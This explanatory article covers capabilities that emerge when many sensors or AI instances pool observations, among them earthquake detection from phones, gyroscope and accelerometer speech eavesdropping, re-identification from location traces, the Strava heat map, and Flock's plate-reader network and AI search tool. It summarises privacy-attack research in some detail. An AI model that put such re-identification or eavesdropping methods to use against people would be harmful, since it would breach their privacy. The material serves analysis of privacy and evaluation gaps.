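# Capabilities that appear only when many AI instances or sensors pool their observations

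## What it means for many AI instances or sensors to pool observations

A group of devices or computer programs can sometimes learn something that none of its members could learn alone. One thermometer measures the temperature of one street, but readings from a thousand can be combined into a map of a city's heat. Combining records can also reveal information about people. Suppose a doorbell camera records a grey van at 8:05, a café's till records a purchase at 8:20, and a fitness app records a run that ended on a certain corner. Someone with all three records may be able to work out who drove the van, though someone with only one probably can't. Seismologists, security researchers and privacy researchers have studied versions of this effect for years. People who work on AI safety have taken it up more recently because companies now run very large numbers of AI systems at once, and each system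 receives different information.

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, or one device with its sensors. A *fleet* is all the instances that can share observations with one another or send them to a common store. Its members may come from different makers and serve different owners. *Pooling* means combining observations that different instances made separately, and a *pooled capability* is something a fleet can do with its combined observations that no instance can do with its own. Combining the observations may be fairly simple, and often a single instance could do it if it had everyone's data.

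A *side channel* is an unintended signal, such as vibration, that reveals information a device wasn't built to collect. *Re-identification* means attaching a name, or another account, to a record whose name was removed or withheld. The facts it uses are often trivial. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives "lives in Texas" and "never capitalizes sentences" as examples of facts that may identify nobody alone but help pick out a person when an investigator matches them against other records.

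In a *single-model evaluation*, a tester gives one model, or one agent built on it, a task and scores the result. (An agent here is a program in which a model takes actions, such as searching the web or opening files.) The test measures what the model can do with the material available to it, so it cannot reveal a pooled capability unless the tester supplies the pooled material.

### Observations, attempts and division of labour

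Groups outperform their members for several reasons that are easy to confuse. A fleet may have more observations than any one member, make more attempts at a problem, use more computing power on it, or divide the work among its members.

Extra attempts help most when a right answer is easy to recognise, as with a password or a proof that a computer can check. Otherwise someone has to choose among the answers, which can lose most of the advantage. For 98.4% of the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The best single model got 90.5% right, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to a shared mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the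 same tendency among 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Dividing labour mostly makes work faster. If one agent writes a program while another tests it and a third drafts the manual, the work finishes sooner, and each agent has less to keep track of.

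An advantage counts as a pooled capability in the sense above only if it comes from extra observations. One way to check is to imagine a single instance with unlimited time. It could make the hundred attempts one after another, and it could write, test and document the program by itself. But if it had only the readings from a phone on one side of town, it could not work out what a phone on the other side recorded at noon, however long it thought.

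An agent that reads ten public websites in turn ends up with the same observations as ten agents that read one each, so for public data the fleet's advantage may just be speed. Pooling differs most clearly from one agent working alone when an observation was available only at one place and time, or only to an instance with permission to see it.

### Averaging many readings of one quantity

Extra observations help in two rather different ways. The simpler one is to measure the same thing many times and take the average. Suppose that each thermometer in a park is typically off by 2 degrees, some too high and some too low. When the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The spread of a sum of N independent errors grows only with the square root of N, and the average divides that sum by N, so the typical error of the average is

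s / √N

where s is the typical error of one reading. With 100 thermometers it falls from 2 degrees to 0.2, a tenfold cut. Bell (1999), in *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement*, written for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, gives this formula and warns of diminishing returns: 20 readings are only slightly better than 10, and between 4 and 10 will usually do. That is sensible advice for a technician with one instrument. A fleet is in a different position, since its readings may cost next to nothing. A hundredfold cut in error takes 10,000 readings and a thousandfold cut takes a million, which is out of reach in a laboratory but not for an app on a million phones. A signal far too faint for any one phone can then stand out from the noise.

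The rule covers only random error. Bell contrasts this with systematic error, where the same influence affects every reading and "you learn nothing extra just by repeating measurements". If the factory set all the park's thermometers half a degree too high, the average of a million readings will also be half a degree too high. A fleet still has some advantage over a single device, whose own fault affects all its readings. If a hundred thermometers have unrelated faults, those will average out too, and only the faults they share will remain. Chemists often face the same problem, and Eurachem's leaflet *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty* (2015) covers when one may divide by the square root and when one may not.

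Partial overlap between errors has a formula of its own. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two readings, then N readings are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 sounds harmless, yet it makes 100 readings worth about 9, so that the error falls threefold instead of tenfold. And no fleet with that correlation, however large, can ever be worth more than 10 independent readings.

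AI copies that answer the same question are close to the worst case for pooling. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small models for quantities that can only be estimated, and collected 2.5 million answers. About nine tenths of the variation in error came from the mistake that all copies of a model shared on a given question. By the formula above, thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Teams of thirty reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%. Without the shared mistake, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' answers much closer together but didn't reduce the shared mistake. Larger models may do better at such estimates, but thirty copies with the same training and the same question still add no new observations, unlike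 thirty copies that each read a different thermometer.

### Combining different facts about one person

The other way in which observations help is by elimination. Each one rules out some possibilities, and different observations rule out different ones.

Someone in a town of 100,000 people has left behind an anonymous record. One AI instance has learned that the person cycles to work along the river, as 1 in 50 residents do. Another has learned that the person works at the hospital (1 in 100), and a third that they buy coffee at the station before six in the morning (1 in 40). Separately, these facts leave 2,000, 1,000 and 2,500 candidates, too many for any one instance to identify the person. If the facts are independent of one another, any two together leave between 20 and 50 candidates. All three together fit 1 in 200,000 people, so the expected number of residents who fit is 0.5.

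Although the expected number of matching residents is one half, at least one resident must fit, because somebody left the record. Each of the other 99,999 residents has a 1 in 200,000 chance of fitting, so the chance that none of them does is about 61%. A person who fits all three facts is therefore probably the only one, but there is about a 39% chance that someone else fits too. A fourth independent fact, true of 1 person in 20, would raise the chance that nobody else fits to about 97.5%.

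Narrowing 100,000 people down to one takes 16.6 halvings. The three facts provide 5.6, 6.6 and 5.3 halvings, or 17.6 in total. The halvings from independent facts add up, so a few unremarkable facts can identify someone as a name would. The best-known demonstration, which Lermen and colleagues cite, is the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together are enough to single out 87% of the United States population.

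All of this assumed that the facts were independent, and facts about people seldom are. Suppose that half of the hospital's staff buy their coffee at the station before six, because that is when the early shift arrives. Then learning about the coffee narrows the search much less once we know that the person works at the hospital. Cycling and the hospital leave 20 people, and the coffee cuts them to 10, rather than the 0.5 we got by simple multiplication. If hospital staff instead hardly ever went near the station, the combination would be rarer than the multiplication suggests, and the person who fits it would be easier to find. To work out how identifying a set of facts is, we need to know how often they occur together, which we can't get from their separate frequencies.

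In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California overturned a robbery conviction partly because of this mistake. Witnesses in Los Angeles had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and a mustache in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor assigned a frequency to each trait without evidence, multiplied the frequencies, and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would match. The court objected, among other things, that men with beards usually have mustaches too, so the prosecutor could not multiply 1 in 10 by 1 in 4 as if the traits were independent.

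The court then made a further point, which holds even if the multiplication is right. In an appendix it worked out that, among about 12 million couples of whom at least one matches, there is a 41% chance that a second couple matches too. Rarity in the population is a different thing from uniqueness in it. (For the town, the court's formula gives a 23% chance of a double, lower than the 39% implied above. The court assumed only that some couple matches, while the town calculation starts from a particular person who does.)

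The court also noted that the witnesses in that case might have been mistaken. Such errors affect elimination more than averaging. A single false fact among three removes the right person from the list and may leave an innocent one on it, whereas one bad thermometer among a hundred barely changes the average. If each fact is 90% likely to be true and the errors are independent, all three are true only 73% of the time.

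### Distributed knowledge

Before anyone compares the three lists in the town, the fleet already has what computer scientists and logicians call *distributed knowledge* of who left the record. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proposed that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact. In their smallest example, one member knows that A is true and another knows that A implies B. The group then has distributed knowledge of B, even though neither member knows B.

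Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, defines this precisely using possible worlds, which are the ways things could be as far as an agent can tell. An agent knows whatever is true in every world it has not ruled out. For a group, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains, only the worlds that no member has ruled out remain. In the town example, there is one world per resident, in which that resident left the record. The instances keep 2,000, 1,000 and 2,500 worlds, and the group keeps those on all three lists. If one name remains, the fleet has distributed knowledge of who it was. If two remain, it has distributed knowledge only that it was one of the two. Because knowledge in this logic is all or nothing, the concept suits elimination better than averaging, where more readings improve an estimate without ever making it certain.

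Halpern and Moses placed distributed knowledge at the lowest level of a hierarchy. Above it come facts that some member knows, then facts that every member knows, and at the top common knowledge, where everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They call the move up from distributed knowledge *fact discovery*. Their example is deadlock, in which several computers wait for one another and none can proceed. The group's combined information is enough to establish that the system is stuck, but a detection procedure has to bring that information together before any machine knows it. They also observe that the levels coincide when all processors share one memory and their knowledge depends only on what is in it. In principle, then, when a fleet reports to a common store, every instance that can read the store can learn whatever follows from the combined data.

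How members share information can matter too. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares 12 definitions of distributed knowledge, which differ, for instance, in whether members can exchange only sentences or can also share what they know in other ways, such as by merging their databases. Members who merge everything can sometimes rule out a possibility that members restricted to sentences cannot, because no sentence in the language distinguishes it from the others. Sensors that upload raw readings loosely resemble members who merge everything, while AI agents that send each other written summaries are more like members restricted to sentences. If an agent leaves a detail out of its summary, the other agents cannot combine it with their own observations.

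On all of these definitions, distributed knowledge is hypothetical. Galimullin and Kuijer stress that the members need only be *able* to learn the fact by combining what they know. A fleet can therefore have such knowledge and never use it, because its members may have no reason to talk or may not realise that their information is useful to the others. Even a common store guarantees little in practice, because real systems have to work out what follows from their information, whereas the standard logic treats every agent as if it had already done so. Three lists can sit on the same server for years without anyone comparing them. AI agents often fail to combine their facts even when they have been told to reach a decision together. In tests reported in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), groups whose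 members each held part of the evidence chose correctly 30.1% of the time, against 80.7% for a single agent that had all of it.

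## Phone motion sensors that detect earthquakes and pick up speech

Google's earthquake alerts avoid the difficulty those agents had. The phones all report to a server that combines their observations, so no phone has to determine that its observation matters to another. Every Android phone contains an accelerometer, a chip that senses changes in motion and is normally used to rotate the screen when the owner turns the phone sideways. It can also detect the ground shaking.

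Stogaitis (2025), writing for Google in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, explains that an earthquake sends out a fast P-wave and a slower, more damaging S-wave. When a phone lying still detects a possible P-wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server. The server compares signals from many phones, decides whether an earthquake is under way, and estimates its location and strength. It then alerts phones that the S-wave has not yet reached.

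### Detecting earthquakes with ordinary phones

A single shaking phone is not enough to show that there is an earthquake, because someone may have bumped the table or a lorry may have gone past. Many phones shaking at once are much harder to explain that way. As an invented example, suppose that a town has 1,000 phones lying still, and that each gets a jolt in one out of every 1,000 ten-second intervals. On average, one phone is shaking in any given interval. Ten or more will shake in the same interval by chance about once in three years, and twenty or more almost certainly not even once in the age of the universe. A server that requires twenty phones to shake at once can therefore ignore bumped tables, even though no single phone can distinguish a bumped table from an earthquake.

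The calculation assumes that the jolts have unrelated causes. Heavy thunder could shake every phone in a district at once, and more phones in that district would not help, just as averaging does not remove an error that all the thermometers share. Phones spread across a region do help, because their combined record shows how the shaking travels, which no single phone can measure. An earthquake reaches nearby phones first and distant ones later, and its P-wave crosses the region far faster than sound does.

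Google began sending earthquake alerts based on phone detections in New Zealand and Greece in April 2021 and had expanded to 98 countries by the end of 2023. The main scientific account is *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which reports an average of 312 detected earthquakes a month over three years of operation, with magnitudes from 1.9 to 7.8. By July 2025 the total number of detections had passed 18,000. Most of the earthquakes were too small to matter, and Google issued alerts for just over 2,000 of them, sending 790 million alerts to individual phones. Stogaitis estimates that the number of people with access to an earthquake warning system grew from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion in 2025, largely because of Android.

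By June 2026, the system had grown to more than 2.5 billion phones and had warned 11.4 million people before an earthquake in Venezuela reached them (Nield, 2026, *Got an Android phone?*). By October, it had sent more than a billion alerts, and Google was extending it to more than 200 countries and regions (Kerns, 2026, *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*).

Stogaitis gives three examples of how much time people got:

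| Earthquake | Magnitude | First alert after the start | Warning time | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, November 2023 | 6.7 | 18.3 seconds | Up to 15 seconds near the epicentre, up to a minute farther away | Nearly 2.5 million people |
| Nepal, November 2023 | 5.7 | 15.6 seconds | 10 to 60 seconds | Over 10 million alerts |
| Turkey, April 2025 | 6.2 | 8.0 seconds | A few seconds to 20 seconds | Over 11 million alerts |

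The warning times for Nepal and Turkey are for people who felt moderate to strong shaking. A later and fuller evaluation of the Turkish case, *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026), reports that over 16 million people were alerted. The server detected the earthquake 5.3 seconds after it began. The evaluation reports 90% true positives and 99% precision, so about 1% of the alerts were false alarms. People don't seem to mind an occasional unnecessary alert, as 79% of those in Google's own survey who received one and then felt nothing still called it very helpful.

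Estimating an earthquake's strength has been harder than detecting it. Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) notes that the system underestimated the two powerful earthquakes that struck Turkey in 2023. The first seconds of an earthquake contain little information about its eventual size, and waiting for more data shortens the warning. Google says that the median error of its first estimate has fallen over three years from 0.50 to 0.25 on the magnitude scale. In terms of energy released, this is a drop from a more than fivefold error to a little over twofold.

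A single phone registers shaking but can't identify the cause, so someone who tested one would correctly conclude that it can't detect earthquakes on its own. Detecting earthquakes is therefore a pooled capability in the strict sense.

### Spoken digits from a gyroscope

Sound, like ground movement, makes vibrations that reach a phone's motion sensors. In 2014, three researchers at Stanford and the Israeli defence company Rafael studied whether speech leaves a usable trace in the gyroscope, which measures rotation (Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly, *Gyrophone*, 2014). They chose the gyroscope partly because apps, and even web pages, could read it without asking the user, whereas an app needs permission to use the microphone.

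A gyroscope is a very poor microphone. Phones in 2014 let apps read the gyroscope at most 200 times a second, whereas a telephone line samples sound 8,000 times a second. A listener would not have recognised the result as speech, so the researchers trained software to recognise a few words from the distorted traces. They chose the digits because a credit card number is worth stealing even without the rest of the conversation. With "oh" as an alternative to "zero", there were 11 words, so random guessing would be right 9% of the time.

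After training on recordings of a person's voice, the software could identify 65% of that person's words using one phone. For strangers' voices, it identified 17% of the words in a mixed group of men and women, 26% among women only and 23% among men only. It did no better than guessing on strangers when it used a second phone model. With the first model, it could also tell which of ten people was speaking about half the time.

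The researchers then imagined a meeting where several people have phones on the table. When they repeated the test with the known speaker using combined readings from two phones, recognition rose from 65% to 77%.

That figure is the best-known evidence that pooling makes motion sensors better at picking up speech, but it is weak. The test set had 44 recordings, so adding the second phone raised the number of correctly recognized words by about five. That difference could well be luck, although the two weaker recognition methods in the study also improved. Michalevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently say the combined signal resembled the original speech more closely, and that their software may simply have benefited from more data. They did not report testing two phones on strangers' voices, the case that would matter most to an eavesdropper.

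A test on a single phone would have revealed most of this leak. Its 65% result would have understated the danger by 12 percentage points but would still have shown that the phone wasn't safe.

### PitchIn and the claim that only several devices suffice

Three years later, Han and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon made a stronger claim in *PitchIn* (2017). They argued that an eavesdropper can recover intelligible speech from the motion data of several ordinary devices, but not from that of one alone. They were concerned with sensors in homes and offices, in television remotes, game controllers and building monitors, whose readings may all end up in one company's database. A thief who broke into the database would have all the readings without touching any device.

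Gyrophone and PitchIn rely on the same principle. Each sensor samples too slowly to follow speech, but several sensors sampling at different moments can fill the gaps in one another's readings.

PitchIn also used a harder test than Gyrophone, which trained software on a short list of words. Han and colleagues recruited 230 people online to write down the words they heard in the reconstructed recordings. The words were names of people, cities and companies, and the numbers from one to ten. Listeners knew which of these groups each word came from, as a substitute for the context of a real conversation. In the best conditions, they got 79% of the words right for geophones (the ground-vibration sensors seismologists use), 53% for accelerometers and 35% for gyroscopes.

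In one of the paper's comparisons, listeners made out 7% of the words when four gyroscopes all took readings at the same instants, and 30% when the readings were staggered evenly. The amount of data was the same in both cases, so the gain came from each sensor observing moments that the others had missed. Averaging differs in that it helps even when all the sensors measure at the same time.

Han and colleagues, however, recorded with only one physical sensor of each kind and simulated the others by computer, with random noise modelled on the real sensor's. The simulated sensors had unrelated errors and sat in exactly the same spot, whereas real devices differ in position, make and clock time. *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (2019) later pointed out that the simulated sensors also took readings faster than phones allow. The speech came from only about a metre away, which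 Han and colleagues themselves called generous to the eavesdropper. PitchIn shows that the principle works on realistic signals, but not that anyone could do this with the objects on a real coffee table.

At the slowest sampling rate that Han and colleagues tried on single sensors, listeners recognised very little speech, even from a microphone. A tester who checked only one device at that rate would have wrongly approved it.

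### Whether a voice in the air reaches the sensors

Both studies assumed that speech reaches the sensors. Anand and Saxena (2018), in *Speechless*, doubted this for a conversation near a phone, the case people worry about most. Gyrophone's first author confirmed to them that its loudspeaker, which had a subwoofer, stood on the same surface as the phone, so the vibration might have travelled through that surface instead of the air.

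Anand and Saxena tested this with one phone model and several sources of sound. With a loudspeaker at full volume on the same table, the accelerometer's readings swung by up to 7 metres per second squared, against about 0.1 in a quiet room. When they moved the loudspeaker to a different surface and kept the volume the same, the readings fell to the quiet-room level. Laptop speakers on the same table produced a faint response to low tones and none to speech. Five women and five men also read out digits ten centimetres from the phone, first in a normal voice and then shouting as loudly as they could, and neither left a trace in the readings. Anand and Saxena concluded that Gyrophone's signal had probably come through the table, and that motion sensors threaten the privacy of speech only in limited situations.

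This is good evidence that any effect of a live voice is small, but weaker evidence that there is none, because the study looked for visible changes in the readings and did not train software to search for hidden ones. Trained software can detect much more. Anand and Saxena saw no effect of speech on the gyroscope even with the loudspeaker at full volume on the same table, yet Gyrophone's software had recognised most of one person's spoken digits from a gyroscope at a much lower volume. The two studies used different phones, which may explain part of the gap. Anand and Saxena allowed for an effect they had not seen by listing the gyroscope as "possibly" affected in that arrangement.

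Their experiment also tested one phone. They mentioned using multiple sensors in future work, but by the square-root rule, sixteen phones around a conference table would give an eavesdropper only a fourfold reduction in random noise. A conversation can affect only the phones in the room, far fewer than the thousands an earthquake shakes at once, so the success of Google's system is weak evidence that pooling would work for speech.

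### Sound from the phone's own loudspeaker

Later researchers mostly turned from airborne speech to a much stronger source, the phone's own loudspeaker. It shakes the phone when someone takes a call on speakerphone or plays a voice message. The 2019 paper that criticised PitchIn and shares authors with *Speechless* found that this sound reaches the phone's own motion sensors, and that accelerometers pick it up much better than gyroscopes. *Speechless* had tested a phone's loudspeaker only with a second phone's sensors.

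In *Learning-based Practical Smartphone Eavesdropping with Built-in Accelerometer* (2020), a team with members at McGill and Zhejiang universities then challenged the view that the threat was minor. According to the paper, people thought so because the sensors seemed to pick up only speech that travels through something solid, and only a narrow band of its frequencies. Even if the first limit holds, the sensors can pick up sound from the phone's own loudspeaker, because it travels through the phone's solid body.

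Progress after that was fast. *I Spy You* reports that software recognised between 53% and 60% of words from vocabularies of 2,000 to 10,000 words, compared with Gyrophone's vocabulary of 11. In *EarSpy*, Mahdad, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that even the small speaker people hold to their ear can leave traces in motion sensor readings, because manufacturers have been fitting more powerful ones.

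Each phone model vibrates in its own way, so software trained on one model did badly on others. In *From Profiling to Parameterization* (July 2026), Ji, Wang and Zhang reported software that recognised 46% of words on average, and 68% at best, on phones that had played no part in its training. An earlier system recognised 5% when given no data from the target phone. Ji, Wang and Zhang did not test headphones or earpieces because they expect the vibrations from those to be much weaker.

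These results have overtaken part of PitchIn's claim. An app that can read a single phone's motion sensors quickly enough can now recover around half of what the phone's loudspeaker plays. The comparison is inexact, because PitchIn dealt with sound from outside the device and with human listeners, and modern speech software can understand recordings that people can't. Still, the claim that no single device could recover speech partly reflected the methods of 2017. Any claim that a capability exists only in a fleet depends on how well someone has tested the single instance, and a better method may later achieve the same result without pooling.

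This later work doesn't overturn the finding about live voices, because it studies a different path to the sensors. As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that a phone's sensors can reveal what its own loudspeaker plays, and fair evidence that they can reveal something about what a loudspeaker on the same table plays. *Speechless* remains the most direct test of whether they can pick up people talking in a room, and its result was negative.

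### What phone makers have limited

Phone makers limited how often apps could read motion sensors before anyone worried that the sensors could pick up speech. In 2014, to save power, Android allowed apps 200 readings a second and the iPhone allowed 100. Most web browsers allowed no more than 25. Michalevsky and colleagues proposed that phones should pass only slow movements to apps by default, and that an app that needed more should have to ask permission.

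Google later adopted something similar but less strict. Since Android 12, released in 2021, apps have received at most 200 readings a second unless they declare a special permission. If the user switches off the microphone for the whole phone, the cap applies even to apps with that permission. Few developers seem to have needed the faster rate, since fewer than 4% of the apps that used it on Android 10 declared the permission on Android 12. But the permission offers users little protection by itself, because Android grants it without showing them a prompt, as Ji and colleagues noted in their July paper.

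The cap is effective against software that recognizes whole sentences. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, November 2026) measured word recognition on six recent phones, again for sound from the phone's own loudspeaker. The software got 52% of words right without the cap and 2.3% with it. The researchers also found that 26 of 50 models released between 2020 and 2026 gave apps faster readings through another part of the system, which the cap did not cover. Some did so even after the user had switched off the microphone and camera. The researchers have told the manufacturers, who could close the gap by applying the same cap there.

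Even if the cap had no gaps, some of the older risk would remain. Gyrophone recognised digits from a known speaker in 2014 under the same limit of 200 readings a second. The limit also applies to each phone separately, while pooling lets several slow sensors do the work of a fast one. Han and colleagues warned in 2017 that slowing down each device may therefore not be enough, and suggested limiting the total number of readings that all the devices in a room may take together.

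No phone maker could enforce such a limit alone, since one room may hold phones from several companies, along with a watch, a television remote and a game controller. It is also unclear how much protection the limit would add. The 2.3% result is for one phone, and Gyrophone, the only one of these studies to combine readings from real phones under a cap of this kind, used two phones and 44 spoken words.

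## Cameras and fitness trackers that reveal movements when combined

Pooling affects location records much more clearly than speech. A phone mast records which phones connected to it and when, and a roadside camera records which cars went past. A single mast or camera can't track anyone beyond its range, but the combined records of many show where each phone or car went.

### Why four sightings are usually enough

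Phone companies have often shared location records with researchers after replacing each customer's name with a code. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied how much protection the code gives, using fifteen months of records from 1.5 million people. Each point in a record gave a time to the nearest hour and a place to the nearest mast. They picked a few points at random from one person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people.

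Places and times can identify a person by the same process of elimination as habits in the hospital example. Suppose 1 person in 100 was near a given mast in a given hour. One such sighting would leave 15,000 candidates out of 1.5 million. Four independent sightings would leave, on average, 0.015 people besides the right one. Real sightings aren't independent, since neighbours who work in the same district are often near the same masts in the mornings and evenings, so de Montjoye and colleagues had to measure uniqueness in real data.

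The four points can come from different observers. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, mention sources such as geotagged tweets, online check-ins and seeing someone make a call. Privacy researchers call such information *auxiliary knowledge*, meaning what an observer already knows and can combine with new observations. Four acquaintances who each met a person once could together pick out that person's record, though probably none of them could do it alone.

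The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam disputed this kind of result in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He was criticizing a later study by de Montjoye and other colleagues, in which four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million credit card users, but his argument applies to phone records too. The 1.1 million were probably a sample from about 22 million cardholders, and someone can be unique in a sample without being unique in the population. El Emam simulated a population in which everyone who wasn't unique had exactly one double. A 5% sample leaves out most people's doubles, so about 95% of its members will look unique even if nobody in the population is. He concluded that the true figure for credit cards was probably below 1%.

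Farzanehfar and colleagues tested El Emam's method on the phone records of a million people. Two points singled out 86% of a sample of 200,000. From that, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but they singled out 69%. The prediction was too low because people who share their points with anyone often share them with many others, while the method assumes they share them with at most one. Such large groups show up even in a small sample. Farzanehfar and colleagues also proved that the method always gives the lowest possible estimate.

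With four points, 98% of the million people were unique. For a country of 60 million, their model estimates 93%, though the minimum they could prove was 22%. A fifth point raises the proven minimum to 87%. The result varies between places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen, and that further points added little.

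El Emam's objection therefore mostly fails for phone records. A better objection is that a unique record can still be hard to find. The 95% figure depends on the observer's four points being correct and all appearing in the data. *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested seven existing methods on real data, matching a week of phone records from 2.16 million people in Shanghai with locations that 56,683 of the same people had sent to the social network Weibo. All seven scored below 20% on a measure that gives partial credit for ranking the right person near the top. The two sources often placed the same person in different locations at a given time, and Weibo had only about four records per person, mostly from one or two places. New methods that tolerated such mismatches did more than 17% better.

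Publishers can try to make matching harder by altering the data. Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, studied a public dataset of 100,000 people in Japan in which the publishers had disguised the map and the dates. The overall pattern of activity was enough to recover both, and a few observations were then often enough to single someone out. Protections strong enough to prevent this made the data useless for research.

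### The Strava heat map

Combined location records can also reveal a secret about a group without identifying any of its members. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' exercise, which it described as "aggregated and anonymized". The map combined more than a billion runs, rides and other activities by more than 10 million people, according to road.cc's *Strava launches new Global Heatmap based on 1 billion activities*. The following January, the Australian conflict analyst Nathan Ruser noticed that it showed American military bases in war zones. In Europe and North America there was too much activity for a base to stand out. Meyer (2018) explains in *How a Fitness Tracking App Exposed U.S. Military Secrets* that soldiers and aid workers were almost the only people wearing fitness trackers in places like Iraq and Somalia, so their running routes showed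 up clearly against an empty background. Journalists then used the map to find bases that were not widely known.

Each record showed one person's run. Even a single lap of a perimeter fence would have revealed something, but only to someone who had that record and knew the runner was a soldier. With the combined map, people who knew nothing about the individual runners could see where to look.

In March 2018 Strava restricted street-level detail to registered users, began updating the map monthly, and removed the data of people who had switched their settings to private. It also hid little-used routes until several people had recorded activities there. CNNMoney's *Strava tweaks map settings that inadvertently displayed military sites* (2018) points out that a base where several soldiers exercise would still appear, and that anyone could register. The new threshold gave more protection to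 a person alone, such as the guard walking around a power plant in C4ISRNET's *What is the half-life on a map?* (2018). It did not affect the old maps, which were already public.

### What a network of Flock cameras adds

A licence plate leads to a car's registered owner, so tracking cars does not require matching anonymous records. Flock Safety, an American company, sells roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their plates. One camera records that a particular car passed one spot at a particular time. There are about 120,000 Flock devices in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. In Oakland, California, 293 plate readers made more than 638 million readings in 2025, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. That is about 6,000 readings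 per device per day.

The cameras send their readings to Flock's servers, where police can search them together. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), notes that even the police chief of the smallest town can search readings from across the country. The network can show which towns a car has passed through and how often it returns to a street.

Combined camera records can also show who travels with whom. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, quotes Flock's advertisement for a feature that finds "vehicles frequently seen together". One camera might record two cars passing within a minute of each other every morning, but they could belong to neighbours who work the same hours. If cameras in five distant towns record the same two cars close together, coincidence is much less likely.

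For years, Flock told the public that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals". This is defensible for a single camera, which can't see where a car goes next, but it describes the network poorly. Flock's website features a police major's praise for FlockOS, which combines the company's sensor feeds on one screen. According to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, the major said that officers had watched suspects' vehicles arrive and "tracked them across the city".

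### OS Investigate

In August 2026, WIRED reported that Flock was testing an AI tool, OS Investigate, that finds people and vehicles by how they move. Its reporters had reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The files contained the search forms and ready-made requests, but not the AI model's instructions or the checks Flock runs on its servers. The reporting is therefore good evidence of what Flock built the tool to do, but only weak evidence of how well it works.

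An ordinary plate search starts with a car that police already suspect. Constantin (2026), in *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement*, explains that in many of the new searches, an officer instead enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the tool returns vehicles or people that fit. Of the ready-made requests that WIRED examined, 19 concern patterns of movement, and 14 of those need no plate, name or physical description. One request looks for likely witnesses among the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over two weeks. Another finds vehicles that visited at least three shops in three days.

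The tool reportedly also connects camera readings with police case files, arrest records, emergency call logs and commercial identity databases. It can then attach a name, address, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a plate. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* describes internal material that presented an earlier Flock product, Nova, as a way to "jump from LPR to person", where LPR stands for licence plate reader.

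Flock didn't dispute these capabilities. Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports that the company's spokesperson called OS Investigate a separate product from the plate readers and said it helps investigators work with information their agencies can already access. The company also said the finished product may differ from the test version. The point about access is reasonable if officers could lawfully have opened each record themselves, but the tool goes beyond providing access by comparing the records.

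Understaffed police forces have a practical reason to want such help, because a detective who needs witnesses to a shooting would otherwise have to knock on doors and may never meet the driver who passes every evening at the same hour. Supporters call Flock's cameras a force multiplier, and some officers credit them with drops in violent crime. A serving officer told WIRED that the witness search made him "slightly uncomfortable" but that police need every tool available. A former officer, Noel Pichardo, thought the tool sounded "completely insane". Both comments appear in Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*.

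The ACLU objects above all to searches that begin without a suspect. Stanley argued in 2025 that Flock was starting to use its network to generate suspicion instead of investigating it. He doubted that any driving pattern is typical of criminals without also fitting far more innocent people. When a crime is rare, even a search that flags a small share of innocent drivers can return mostly innocent people. Suppose that thieves use 20 of a city's 100,000 cars, and that a search for cars that visit many shops finds all 20, along with 2% of the rest. Only about 1% of the 2,020 cars returned would be the thieves'. Police could narrow the list with other records, but about 2,000 innocent drivers would already have come under suspicion because they had visited many shops. Stanley also complained that the public knew nothing about the error rates of Flock's pattern searches.

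Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, worried about how officers would phrase their requests. An officer who asks an AI system to find criminal patterns may get a different answer from one who asks whether there are any. Marlow said that with no apparent limits on the requests, police can almost lead the AI to its conclusion.

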